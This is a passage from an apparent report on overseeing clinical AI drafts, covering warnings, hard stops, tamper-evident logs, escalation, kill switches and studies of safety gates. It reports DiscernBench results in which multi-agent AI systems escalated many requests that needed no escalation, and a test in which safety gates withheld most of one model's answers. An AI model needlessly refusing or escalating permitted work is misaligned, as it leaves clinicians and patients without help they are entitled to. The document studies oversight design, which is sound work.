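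Clinicians can also follow a warning that is wrong. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get AI Consult's advice. In 62% of the visits, clinicians changed nothing after seeing the advice. Reviewers judged 115 of the AI's responses potentially harmful, and that advice appeared in the final record in 67 of those cases, or 58%. Clinicians took up beneficial advice in 22% of the cases where the AI offered it.

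That gap probably exaggerates clinicians' attraction to bad advice. The researchers audited the most serious cases and found that many were judgement calls and most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. Clinicians could "follow" such advice without changing anything. The result is still a reason to show the evidence for every ethics finding, including the date of any note it relies on.

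### Requiring a written reason

A required reason adds effort and leaves a record that other people can read. The best evidence for it comes from antibiotic prescribing. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, ran a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. When clinicians prescribed an antibiotic for a respiratory infection that did not call for one, some of them had to enter a justification. Others received monthly emails that told them whether they were among the "top performers", the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. Some clinicians received more than one intervention. MDedge reported these rates of inappropriate prescribing:

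| Group | Before | After | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 |
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 |

The control group also improved a great deal, so the written justification accounts for only about 7 points of the 18-point fall, which is still a substantial effect for a single text box. Peer comparison reduced the rate by about 5 points.

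The antibiotic prompt had an advantage that an ethics finding often lacks. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for a common cold rarely has a good reason, so having to write one down exposes the problem. An oncologist who departs from a recorded request may have an excellent reason. For ethics findings, the text box is therefore less useful as a deterrent than as a way to collect what the clinician knows and the record does not. Compare two entries for the cancer draft:

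> Clinical judgement.

> Spoke with the patient this morning. She no longer wants further chemotherapy and asked about hospice care.

The first entry gives the next clinician no useful information. The second updates the record of the patient's wishes and shows the hospital that the reviewer relied on an outdated note. A specific prompt is more likely to produce an answer like the second. For example, the box could contain the question "Does the patient's request of 3 March still stand, and how do you know?" instead of "Reason for override".

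Ready-made reasons are quicker but riskier. If the menu includes "Discussed with patient", a busy clinician may choose it to close the window, and the record will then describe a conversation that never took place. This is worse than an empty box, because later clinicians and AI drafts may rely on it. Similar evasions have happened with other alerts. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, which summarises the review by Powers and colleagues, describes one study in which researchers suspected that users were entering incorrect data to stay below the level that triggered an alert, and another in which many clinicians took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment even when it produced contradictory notes.

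Hospitals should be careful about copying Penda's peer comparisons. Penda could reasonably praise clinicians for resolving red alerts because most of the alerts were sound. With the hypothetical ethics reviewer, only 27% of flags are correct, so a perfect clinician would override the other 73%. Ranking clinicians by how rarely they override would reward them for accepting incorrect flags. A fairer comparison would count only the overrides that a second reader, reviewing a sample, considers unjustified.

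Writing a reason takes time, and clinicians who have to do it frequently will start typing anything. Requiring one makes sense only for serious findings that clinicians can answer from their own knowledge. The recorded reason may also matter for liability if the patient is later harmed.

### Hard stops

Hard stops change behaviour more than any other kind of alert. Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles about them. Roughly 80% to 90% of the studies that measured process, such as whether a clinician ordered the right test, found an improvement, as did a similar share of those that measured outcomes. Three of the four studies that compared hard stops with soft ones found hard stops more effective. In the fourth, on reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient, both kinds worked better than no alert and neither was better than the other.

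None of these studies compared adverse event rates under the two kinds of alert, so they do not show which is safer. Clinicians also found ways around hard stops. One hospital blocked a note template until the doctor had recorded the purpose of chemotherapy. Doctors did not record the purpose more often, and they reported avoiding the template. Clinicians accepted hard stops more readily where the designers involved users, responded quickly to complaints and kept the stops rare.

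#### A trial that ended early

The clearest evidence of the risks of hard stops comes from a trial that Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2010. The trial concerned patients taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination that makes bleeding much more likely. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, quotes Strom as calling this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

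The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to a "nearly hard stop". This alert blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers wanted clinicians to go at least ten minutes without reordering the drug. Clinicians did so after 57.2% of alerts in the nearly hard stop group and 13.5% in the control group.

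The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the new group had waited too long for a drug they needed. Two of the delays involved the antibiotic and two involved warfarin. None of the four patients came to harm. The group had received 194 alerts, so roughly one alert in 50 led to a clinically important delay.

The definition of success may have hidden part of this problem. About 300 patients a year at the Pennsylvania hospitals received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, but a clinician who gave up on an order the patient needed would still have counted as giving the desired response. An ethics system can make the same mistake if it treats every abandoned recommendation as a corrected fault.

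The board had at first rejected the study because its members thought the new alert would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave patients with the usual arrangement. The hospitals later had a pharmacist call anyone who ordered both drugs to discuss whether the prescription should change.

#### Hard stops for ethics findings

A hard stop on treatment after a refusal would be dangerous for the drowsy student with meningitis, who needs antibiotics at once and may not be capable of refusing them. A hard stop on a blood transfusion is easier to defend when the record contains a valid refusal, because nobody can undo a transfusion and a second person can read the refusal in a minute or two. But a bleeding patient may have changed their mind since signing the refusal, and if so, the stop must be lifted.

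The second person must therefore be reachable whenever the hard stop can appear, including at night. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* gives a pharmacist and a medical specialist as examples of experts the clinician may have to consult. For a disputed refusal, the second person would more often be a senior clinician who has not already approved the plan. An emergency route can let the clinician go ahead alone after declaring that waiting would endanger the patient, provided the decision is reviewed afterwards. For the few cases in which delay is the greater risk, this turns the hard stop into a soft stop with strict conditions.

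Hard stops also depend on accurate findings more than the other forms do, because a mistaken hard stop takes up two people's time and delays the patient's care, while a mistaken note takes the oncologist a few seconds to read.

### Which version to show

Once the system has revised a draft, the designer must choose whether to show the original with the finding, the revision, or both.

Showing the original draft with the review finding is the simplest option, and the only one available if there was no time to revise. But it leaves the clinician to correct the draft, and a warning may not undo the influence of a bad recommendation. Explanations similarly did little to help in the earlier study of deliberately biased AI.

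Showing only the revision makes the answer easier to read but hides the disagreement, even if the reviewer was wrong and the model changed its answer anyway. Readers can see the disagreement if both versions are shown, though they have more to read.

In *CHORAL*, Koh, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how clinicians respond when they can see disagreement inside an AI system. The system uses patients' own reports and data on their sleep, movement and phone use to estimate how their mental health will change before the next visit. Four AI agents separately assess depression, anxiety, stress and sleep. A fifth combines their assessments, and the four then check the combined version and can object to it, for up to three rounds. Clinicians can open the objections, the evidence for them and the resulting changes.

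Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians in South Korea each read four prepared cases, two from CHORAL and two from a single-agent version that showed no deliberation. They rated both versions from 1 to 7.

| How well the system helped or suited clinicians | Single agent | CHORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying alternative interpretations | 4.25 | 5.41 |
| Finding grounds to challenge the assessment | 4.45 | 5.07 |
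| Separating what to rely on from what to verify | 4.61 | 5.11 |
| Amount and organisation of information | 4.70 | 4.50 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. One participant said that a clinician who disagreed with the single agent still had to work out which part of its reasoning was wrong. With CHORAL, some went back to the patient's data to decide which interpretation had better support.

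These are clinicians' opinions about prepared cases. The study did not measure whether they relied on the right parts of the output, and it compared two complete systems that differed in more than whether disagreement was visible. The disagreements concerned prognosis, not ethics. Even so, an oncologist needs to be able to find grounds for a challenge when a reviewer and a draft conflict.

Few participants wanted to read the whole deliberation. One asked to see only "where they disagreed, what changed, and what is still unresolved". Applied to the second revision of the cancer draft, that request might lead to a note like this above the answer:

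> The first draft recommended palliative care without mentioning the patient's request of 3 March for all available treatment. This version states the request and keeps the recommendation. Nobody has confirmed whether the request still stands.

If the revision adds missing information without changing the recommendation, a link below the note could open the first draft. If the revision changes the recommendation, for example from palliative care to chemotherapy, the system should show both recommendations with the reasons for each, since the oncologist has to choose between them. If the first draft revealed another patient's diagnosis, the system should not offer it. If the reviewer only asked for a more respectful phrase, the revision can appear without a note, which saves the clinician's attention for findings that affect the decision.

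A label such as "Passed ethics review" may reassure clinicians more than it should. One psychiatrist in the CHORAL study would probably not have read every exchange between the agents, but felt more comfortable knowing that the answer had been checked from several angles. Koh and colleagues point out that all of CHORAL's agents run on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the interface needs to show that the review has finished, it can list what the reviewer checked, such as "Checked against recorded refusals and treatment preferences", without implying that the answer is ethically sound.

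The participants also found the detailed reasoning more useful before a visit than during one, when they were busy with the patient, the medication list and earlier notes. For a planned decision like the one about palliative care, the system can run its review the day before, so the oncologist reads about the request of 3 March in time to prepare for the conversation.

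## Logging findings and escalating them to people

If the oncologist reads the finding, talks to the patient and learns that she has changed her mind, the case is settled, but the hospital can learn from it only if the system keeps a record. Other findings need a decision from someone besides the treating clinician, and the system has to get them to that person in time.

### What a log entry holds

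Most computer systems keep a standard log of events, but medical AI has had no equivalent. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called MedLog. It has nine fields for each use of a model: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and the user's feedback.

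An ethics log also needs the finding, the version of the rule behind it and the system's response. An entry for the pancreatic cancer case, with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | 24 March, 14:10. Treatment question from the oncologist, with a link to the patient's record. |
| Versions | Drafting model 4.2, reviewer 1.7, hospital rule on recorded treatment preferences 2.1. |
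| Inputs | Copy of the question and links to the notes the system retrieved, including the oncology note of 3 March. |
| Drafts | The original and both revisions, in full. |
| Finding | The original recommends palliative care and does not mention the request of 3 March for all available treatment. Severity high. |
| Action taken | Two revisions. The second passed, and the system showed it with a note that nobody had confirmed the request. |
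| Who saw it | The oncologist opened the answer and the note at 14:16. |
| Response and reason | Recommendation accepted on 25 March. "Spoke with the patient this morning. She no longer wants further chemotherapy and asked about hospice care." |
| Outcome | Hospice referral sent on 25 March. Patient's recorded wishes updated the same day. |
| Later assessment | The finding was correct about the draft, but the request was out of date. |

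The entry separates what the system displayed from what the oncologist opened, so that nobody mistakes an unseen warning for an ignored one. Without the last line, someone evaluating the reviewer by counting accepted recommendations might class this finding as a false alarm, even though the draft did omit the request.

The system cannot complete the entry at once because some of the information arrives later. MedLog opens a record when someone calls the model, then adds the output, outcome and feedback as they arrive, so a record exists even if the model returns no output. Software should fill in as much of the entry as possible to save staff time. According to Medical Ethics Advisor (2025), a newsletter for ethics consultants, entering a single consultation in a tracking tool often takes about ten extra minutes. In the cancer entry, staff need to type only the reason and the later assessment.

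A good record also lets someone repeat the decision. The system in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* stores every question it puts to its model, the patient information available at the time, the probability of each option and the rule it applied. Its developers could remove a test result, run the case again and see whether the diagnosis changed. They traced each of four confident errors to a single imaging report. A hospital could test the cancer draft the same way, by removing the note of 3 March and generating the draft again. If the draft stays the same, the note probably had no effect on it.

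An ethics log may become evidence against the people who run it, so they should not be able to alter it unnoticed. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method in which each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. Someone with enough access could still delete the latest entries or replace the whole log, so the ClinGuard design periodically sends the newest hash to an outside party and gives the hospital's oversight staff a read-only copy of the log.

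### Making sure someone acts on the log

In *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens for diabetes risk, the checker flags and records possible problems but never rewrites or blocks a report. Physicians can accept or override each result. A hospital using such a design still has to decide who follows up a flag that the physician leaves unanswered. For the cancer case, a log that nobody reads might contain this:

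> Finding stored. Status: open.

A log that leads to action would add:

> The lead physician of the cancer clinic owns this finding, which is due by 17:00 on 25 March. If it is still open then, the clinic holds the palliative care referral and the deputy lead takes over the finding.

ClinGuard is a design for software that coordinates care, such as a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. It rejects any workflow that lacks a named owner or an escalation route. If a facility does not acknowledge a referral within four hours, the system alerts a case manager. Its developers have tested it only on past and synthetic records, and they point out that software can record who is responsible but cannot supply the staff.

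Someone also needs to be responsible for checking a log with no findings. ClinGuard raises an alarm when the checker approves everything even though the rules have not changed recently. If an ethics reviewer finds nothing in a busy cancer clinic for a month, the drafts may have improved, or an update may have broken the reviewer's access to free-text notes.

### Who receives which finding

A finding should go to the nearest person who can settle it. The deadlines below are suggestions for a hospital to adapt.

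| Finding | Recipient | Deadline | Care in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The draft omits a recorded wish | Treating clinician | Before acting on the draft | Current treatment continues |
| The clinician disputes a serious finding, or two findings conflict | Senior colleague who has not approved the plan | Same day | The team avoids steps it cannot reverse |
| Patient, family and staff disagree about the goals of care | Ethics consultant | Reply within 24 hours, or within the hour if a decision is urgent | Treatment that keeps the options open continues |
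| The same fault recurs across many drafts | AI oversight committee | One week, or the same day if patients are at risk | Clinicians get a warning or lose the affected feature |
| The fault lies in the vendor's model or filter | Vendor, with a copy to the committee | Set in the contract | The hospital uses another approved model or none |

The oncologist can resolve the omitted request by asking the patient about it. If the patient insists on chemotherapy that the oncologist considers harmful, a senior colleague can check the medical reasoning, and an ethics consultant can help the patient and oncologist talk through the disagreement. The vendor should be told about the case only if the model keeps leaving out patients' wishes.

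Some findings should go to offices outside the ethics programme. The VHA (2009), the American health service for veterans, takes this approach to allegations of unethical practice in its handbook for hospital ethics programmes. If an employee appears from the log to have used the software to look up a neighbour's diagnosis, the finding should go to the privacy office. Staff would probably call an ethics consultant less often if the consultant also investigated them.

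Ethics consultants may have little experience with AI. Kusterbeck (2025), in *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults*, reports that Benjamin Collins of Vanderbilt University Medical Center and colleagues searched for ethics consultations involving AI and found none on record. Collins suspected that such problems arise without reaching a consultant. The researchers had to invent cases, including one in which an AI tool recommends an unusual chemotherapy to a patient with advanced cancer and nobody can explain why. Automatic escalation would bring some of these problems to a consultant, but the consultant would also need the log entry and someone who can explain the system.

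An AI oversight committee can supply that knowledge. Kusterbeck's *Growing Demand for Ethics Expertise to Evaluate AI Tools Before Use* describes a proposal for ethicists to discuss AI tools with clinical leaders, the IT department and research staff. Such a committee can act on patterns, but it meets too rarely to handle individual patients.

Ethics services can respond quickly when hospitals organise them to. At Ascension, a large Catholic health system, staff acknowledged 99% of requests about individual patients within 24 hours and began work on 77% the same day and another 14% the next day, according to Health Care Ethics USA's *The Ongoing Journey of Data Visualization in Ascension* (2023). That is fast enough for the cancer case but too slow for a patient who lacks the capacity to decide and is trying to leave the hospital, which Kusterbeck gives as an example of a call that cannot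 wait until the next day. Kusterbeck found no consensus on how fast a service should respond.

### What happens if nobody answers

Every escalation needs a default for when the recipient doesn't respond, because they may be asleep, on leave or in surgery. In a routine case, silence should never count as approval of the draft. Suppose the oncologist asks about the pancreatic cancer patient and then goes off duty without opening the finding. The patient's pain relief and other current care continue, but the clinic does not send the palliative care referral or cancel oncology appointments. After four hours the finding goes to a deputy, and at the end of the next working day to the head of the clinic, who has to decide or name someone who will. The escalation has to end in a decision because the patient may soon be too weak for third-line treatment.

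In an emergency, such as the drowsy student with meningitis, the default should let the physician start treatment at once and send the finding for review afterwards. The American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics Chapter 2* allows treatment without prior consent when a decision is urgent, the patient cannot take part in it, and no surrogate is available. The physician should then inform the patient or surrogate as soon as possible and obtain consent to continue.

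That rule covers cases where nobody can decide. A patient who validly refused blood in advance has already decided, so a transfusion is not authorised just because a senior colleague hasn't replied. The physician should give every other treatment the patient accepts and, if there is reason to think the refusal is invalid or has been withdrawn, keep trying to reach someone.

Systems also need a default for software faults. ClinGuard authorises no action if it cannot confirm which rules apply or cannot write to its log. This default is sensible for a nursing facility referral, although it can be too strict even there. In a bench test, ClinGuard approved none of the referrals, partly because the test records lacked required forms. If the same default applied to the student's antibiotics, a failed log server could delay them.

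### Who has the power to decide

A prompt answer may not settle a finding if whoever gives it cannot make binding decisions, and hospital ethics committees usually cannot. The AMA's *Ethics committees health care institutions* describes their role as advising and educating, and patients and staff do not have to accept their recommendations. Physicians who decline a recommendation should explain their reasoning, and the log is a natural place to record it.

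Hoffman and Tarzian describe a 1987 Maryland requirement that hospitals set up "patient care advisory committees". The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required a mechanism for resolving ethical dilemmas since 1992. These requirements give clinicians somewhere to take a dilemma, but they do not make the answer binding.

Texas gives a committee's decision unusual legal force. Under Section 166.046 of the state's Health and Safety Code, an ethics or medical committee reviews a physician's refusal to continue life-sustaining treatment that the patient's representatives want. If the committee agrees with the physician, the hospital must continue treatment for 25 days (ten before a 2023 amendment) while it looks for another provider. After that, the physician may stop treatment and is legally protected for having followed the procedure.

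In 2005, Texas Children's Hospital used this law to take Sun Hudson, a baby with a fatal bone disorder, off a ventilator against his mother's wishes. The hospital's committee had supported the doctors, and a judge had allowed it. Even under this law, the committee's agreement permits a physician to stop treatment but does not require it. Since 2023 the law has covered only patients who cannot make or communicate decisions, so it would not apply to the cancer patient, who can speak for herself.

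Research ethics boards have much stronger powers, but only over research. In the United States, these powers are set out in the Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human participants. Section 46.109 lets a board approve a study, require changes or reject it, and under section 46.112 the institution's own officials cannot approve a study the board has rejected. Section 46.113 lets the board suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. An ethics board halted the warfarin trial at the University of Pennsylvania.

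A hospital that tests its ethics reviewer in a research study has an outside check on the test. That check normally ends when the study ends and the software enters routine use, so the hospital then has to give someone else the power to switch the software off. It can do this in its own policy, for example by letting the AI oversight committee suspend a feature by majority vote and letting the chair suspend one alone in an emergency. This gives the committee authority over the software but not over a cancer patient's treatment, which she and her oncologist still decide.

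### How many findings people can review

The hypothetical reviewer raises 67 flags a day, or roughly 24,500 a year. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 11 hours a day and 4,100 hours a year, which is more than two full-time jobs. Ten minutes is enough to compare a draft with a finding and a note, but not to talk to a patient.

Few hospital ethics services could handle this many flags. Health Care Ethics USA's *The Clinical Ethics Consultation Benchmarking Collaborative Initial Findings* (2024) reports that 330 American hospitals together handled 9,759 consultations in 2021. The reviewer would raise that many flags in under five months. Hospitals with more than 500 beds averaged almost 160 consultations a year, and the reviewer would raise as many flags in two and a half days.

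Comparing the number of flags with the number of consultations exaggerates the gap, because a consultation can involve several meetings and a flag takes minutes to read. Comparing staff numbers is fairer. The 330 hospitals surveyed had about 66 full-time ethics posts in total, or one for every five hospitals. Reading one hospital's flags would take about eleven times the ethics staff of the average surveyed hospital.

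A hospital can reduce reviewers' workload by triaging the flagged drafts. Someone can read all 22 that score below 0.5, which include most of the faulty ones, and a random fifth of the other 45.

| What a person reads each day | Drafts | Time | Faulty drafts among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged draft | 67 | 11 h 10 min | 18 |
| The 22 lowest-scoring, and 9 of the other 45 | 31 | 5 h 10 min | about 13 |
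| Only the 22 lowest-scoring | 22 | 3 h 40 min | 12 |

The second option cuts the time by more than half and still lets the hospital measure how often the less certain flags are right. It leaves about five faulty drafts a day without a second reader, so the treating clinician has to see those findings as well. A possible breach of confidentiality should go to a person whatever its score, because a single breach can do permanent harm.

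None of these options reveals the 2 faulty drafts a day that the reviewer misses among the 933 it passes. If someone also reads 20 of the passed drafts a day, chosen at random, the hospital can expect to find about 16 missed faults a year, but the reading takes more than three hours a day. A smaller sample, or one limited to drafts for patients with a recorded refusal, would be more practical.

Staff with some ethics training can take part of the work. At Ascension, 45% of consultations about individual patients involved a trained member of a local ethics committee. Bisson and colleagues also think AI agents may document more ethical trade-offs than committees can handle, and recommend structured review templates. But training may bring in more cases. In *Relevance of clinical ethics support services in specialized outpatient palliative care teams*, 41% of hospices with a trained ethics consultant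 on the team reported six or more consultations a year, compared with 23% of those without. Busier hospices may also have been more likely to train someone.

Splitting the review among several AI agents may increase the load on human reviewers. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tested whether eight language models would comply with, refuse or escalate requests based on aviation accidents, police work and emergency management. A single agent deciding alone escalated 3.79% of the requests that needed no escalation. That rose to 28.27% when three specialist agents separately looked for rule violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and a fourth made the decision. Overall accuracy fell from 59% to 55%. With some models, one specialist's concern could outweigh the other two specialists' assessments.

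All three specialists were looking for reasons not to comply, and the study did not cover medicine. But if those rates applied to the 980 sound drafts in the example, needless escalations would rise from 37 to 277 a day. A hospital that uses separate agents for autonomy, confidentiality and fairness should measure how many findings would reach people before it lets the agents page staff.

### Finding patterns and acting on them

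Pooled entries can show that separate problems share a cause. Relias Media's *VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation* gives the example of intensive care teams that repeatedly ask for ethics consultations because they discover a patient's advance directive a week into treatment. The solution is to make directives visible on the first day. If the cancer clinic's log contains many findings based on outdated requests, the clinic needs to ask patients about their wishes more often, and changing the AI model would not help.

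At a hospital in Bern, MedLog recorded the predictions of a model that warns of organ failure in intensive care patients. Doctors had complained about alarms just after admission. The log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were at the bedside anyway, so the hospital stopped sending them those alarms.

The log also showed a fault that nobody at the bedside could see. The average predicted risk fell from 0.18 when a patient's last laboratory results were under 2 hours old to 0.01 when they were over 22 hours old, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The model partly treated a lack of recent tests as a sign of health. An ethics reviewer could make a similar mistake, because it can find an ignored wish only if someone wrote it down. Patients whom staff seldom ask about their wishes, perhaps because they need an interpreter, could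 therefore appear to have the fewest problems.

An overall average can also hide a badly served group. At Mount Sinai in New York, Noori and colleagues logged 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment. For evening appointments, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss them, but 58.5% did. These appointments made up only 0.07% of the records and were for women's health far more often than usual. To find unequal treatment, a hospital therefore has to log all drafts, flagged or not, and compare groups directly.

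Suppose the log shows that drafts omit a recorded wish for 4% of patients who need an interpreter and 2% of other patients. In 100 drafts for the first group, that is four omissions instead of the two expected at the other group's rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2,000 drafts, it is 80 instead of 40, which is almost certainly not chance. Even then, the gap does not prove that the model omits wishes because of a patient's language, since the two groups' notes may differ in length or quality. The committee can test this by running the model on copies of the same cases that differ only in the need for an interpreter, as in the earlier experiment on race.

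Frequent checks will sometimes raise an alarm by chance. Monitoring in Bern used a method called CUSUM to keep a running total of the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women. A small gap adds up if it lasts, while the effect of a single odd period fades. The total briefly crossed its warning line and then fell, and the researchers thought small patient numbers were the likely reason. It is therefore better to investigate after a first alarm than to shut the model down, unless patients are in immediate danger.

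The hospital should set its responses before it sees the numbers. For the interpreter example, it could adopt these steps:

1. When the gap crosses the warning line, the committee investigates within a week, and clinicians see a reminder to check the patient's wishes.
2. If the paired cases confirm the gap, the system stops showing treatment recommendations for the affected patients and keeps producing them in shadow mode.
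3. If the hospital or vendor cannot fix the fault by an agreed date, the committee suspends treatment recommendations for everyone.

The second step creates its own inequality, because patients who need an interpreter lose any benefit the software brings. This is a reason to keep the step brief and, if the recommendations are valuable, to have a person check them instead.

ClinGuard automates part of this process. It has three levels of autonomy: shadow mode, human approval of every action, and independent action on low-risk administrative tasks. It lowers the level automatically after near-misses or when a gap between patient groups widens, and a kill switch stops a whole workflow. The switch took less than a millisecond in the bench test, but agreeing that the evidence justifies a suspension will be slower. Nobody has yet used the kill switch or the automatic lowering in live care.

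The log should show how the committee reached each decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends recording when someone detected the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they used, what they decided and what must happen next. Before a changed model returns to use, the record should contain the reason for the change, a new evaluation and an explicit approval. For the interpreter gap, the new evaluation would repeat the paired cases.

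### Privacy and the fear of surveillance

An ethics log is sensitive because it collects refusals, family conflicts and suspected breaches in one place. Noori and colleagues suggest storing links to clinical data instead of copies, limiting access by role, recording who opens the log, and keeping detailed records for a shorter time than summaries. Staff may later correct or delete a linked note, so the hospital needs a protected copy of whatever the draft relied on. If a draft revealed another patient's HIV result, the hospital can write "another patient's test result" in the entry and store the full text where only the privacy office can open it.

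The log also records how named clinicians respond to criticism. Some will worry that managers may use it against them, and they could protect themselves by typing bland reasons or by taking difficult questions to software the hospital does not monitor. Either response would make the log less useful. There is little direct evidence on how common this is. *Identifying disincentives to ethics consultation requests*, a survey at the University of California San Diego's hospitals, found that 85% of the nurses who replied had faced an ethical dilemma but only 35% had ever asked for a consultation, compared with 92% and 51% of physicians. Fewer than one in ten of the staff replied, and these figures do not show how many did not ask because they feared being watched.

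A hospital can reduce staff's fear of the log by telling them in advance who can see names and for what purpose. People who look for patterns in the log rarely need to know which oncologist dismissed a finding, so they can usually work with coded identifiers. Clinicians should be able to read and correct their own entries. Noori and colleagues note that attributing AI use to one clinician is harder in inpatient teams than in outpatient care, so an entry may name the doctor who was logged in even though a colleague made the decision.

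The log should not be completely anonymous, because somebody must be able to contact the oncologist about a patient who is still waiting for a decision, and the hospital has to investigate deliberate misuse, such as browsing a neighbour's record. The hospital can keep these investigations separate from routine review by requiring a stated reason and a second person's approval before anyone uses the log to investigate an employee.

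## Choosing a response for each finding

A hospital that can revise, withhold, warn, log and escalate needs a rule for choosing among these responses. The most direct comparison is in an August 2026 preprint from Duke University, in which Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran ran the same AI models with blocking, with repair, and with and without a clinician to take over. They tested safety rules, not ethical judgment, but an ethics reviewer can use the same structure.

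### How the Duke system works

The drafting model attaches a "safety card" to each answer. This short form lists the kind of action recommended, the model's confidence, any missing information and which patient's record the model used. Five sets of fixed rules, called gates, then check the answer and the card.

| Gate | What it checks | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Whether the card is complete and readable | Every required field must be present |
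| Authority | Whether the answer stays within its role | An answer labelled as general education must not give a drug dose |
| Completeness | Missing, contradictory or outdated information | The model must not recommend treatment while it lists required information as missing |
| Tool | The record lookups behind the answer | The patient number in a lookup must match the open record |
| Metamorphic | Consistency between two versions of a case | Removing information must not make the answer more specific |

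Each answer receives one of four verdicts: allow, repair, block or escalate. If it breaks several rules, block overrides escalate, and escalate overrides repair. The system allows an answer only if it passes every gate. To repair an answer, the system sends it back at most twice, with instructions for each broken rule. If a violation remains, the verdict becomes escalate.

Only the rule against using the wrong patient's number always blocks. The system does not attempt a repair, because the researchers consider an action on the wrong patient irreversible.

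### What the comparison found

The study uses four measures:

- **Violations reaching the user:** the share of cases in which the user sees an answer that breaks a rule.
- **Violations counting withheld answers:** the same share, with every blocked or escalated answer counted as a violation too.
- **Answers allowed:** the share that the system shows to the user.
- **Repair success:** the share of repair attempts that produce an answer the system can show.

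In the main arrangement, a deferral message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaces every blocked or escalated answer. No clinician actually took over these cases, so the scores assume that the handoff works. A second arrangement removes the handoff and scores the original answer. These are the results for two of the five models on 200 invented cases:

| Model and response | Violations reaching the user | Answers allowed | Violations counting withheld answers | Violations with no handoff |
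|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no checks | 65% | 100% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen 7B, blocking | 3% | 19% | 82% | 82% |
| Qwen 7B, repair | 3% | 21.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, no checks | 11% | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.5, blocking | 0.5% | 89.5% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.5, repair | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Qwen with blocking let almost as few violations reach the user as Sonnet did, but blocking stopped 81% of Qwen's answers. Only 65% of its answers had broken a rule without supervision, so some of the blocks may have been unnecessary. Repair succeeded in only 5 of 103 attempts for Qwen, compared with 21 of 22 for Sonnet. The share of Qwen's answers that were allowed rose to 51.5% with more structured repair instructions, so a hospital should find out why repairs fail before giving up on them.

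Llama 8B, another small model, also succeeded in 21 of 22 repairs, but the system blocked 69 of its 200 answers. Only the wrong-patient rule can block an answer in this arrangement, so the patient number must have failed to match in all 69 cases. Better repair instructions cannot fix this mismatch. The hospital would need a different model or a different way of connecting the model to the records.

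The choice between blocking and repair mattered more when no clinician could take over. The researchers also tested a larger model, Llama 70B, on 2,935 scenarios built from 645 patient encounters at three American hospital sites. With a handoff to a clinician, no violations reached the user under either response. Without it, 8.7% did with blocking and 2.4% with repair. A repaired answer is still safe to show when nobody is available, whereas a block only helps if someone else can answer.

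### What the safety rules missed

An emergency physician then reviewed 50 outputs from the Llama 70B test. In 20 of them, the system had withheld its answer and shown a message instead. The physician rated none of these 20 harmful but found that all of them lacked critical information, which was inevitable because the physician saw only the message. The review therefore cannot show how many of the withheld answers were sound.

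The other 30 outputs were the allowed answers mentioned earlier, and 5 of them were potentially harmful. The physician rated 2 of the 5 at the highest severity, and the errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true rate of potentially harmful answers could plausibly be from 7% to 34%.

A low violation rate is also partly a result of the design, because the same rules both block answers and define violations. On HealthBench Hard, a difficult set of medical conversations, Llama 8B had a 0% violation rate with repair, but the system allowed only 9.8% of the model's answers. None of the rules checks whether an answer respects the patient's wishes, and the metamorphic gate does not compare patients from different groups.

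The completeness gate requires the model to note when clinical data may be outdated. A similar ethics rule would help with the cancer draft, because it could require the model to state that the patient's request dates from 3 March.

### From six conditions to one response

In the Duke system, the verdict depends largely on which rule was broken. Choosing a response to an ethics finding requires more context, because the same fault can call for a different response in an emergency. The finding already includes severity, reversibility and the reviewer's confidence. The choice also depends on urgency, whether a new draft can fix the fault, and whether someone with the authority to decide is available.

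*A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI uses in intensive care in a similar way, by how much harm an error could do, whether the decision is reversible and how much clinical judgment it needs. It is stricter than the scheme below because it confines AI involvement in end-of-life decisions to supervised research and pilots. The framework is based on the consensus of its six authors, and nobody has tested it in practice.

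A simple calculation shows how the conditions interact. Suppose the system can either show a draft with a warning or hold the next step until a second person has checked it. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is correct, *H* the harm if the clinician acts on the fault, *q* the chance that a warning alone prevents this, and *D* the harm caused by waiting. If the second person always catches the fault, holding the step does less expected harm when

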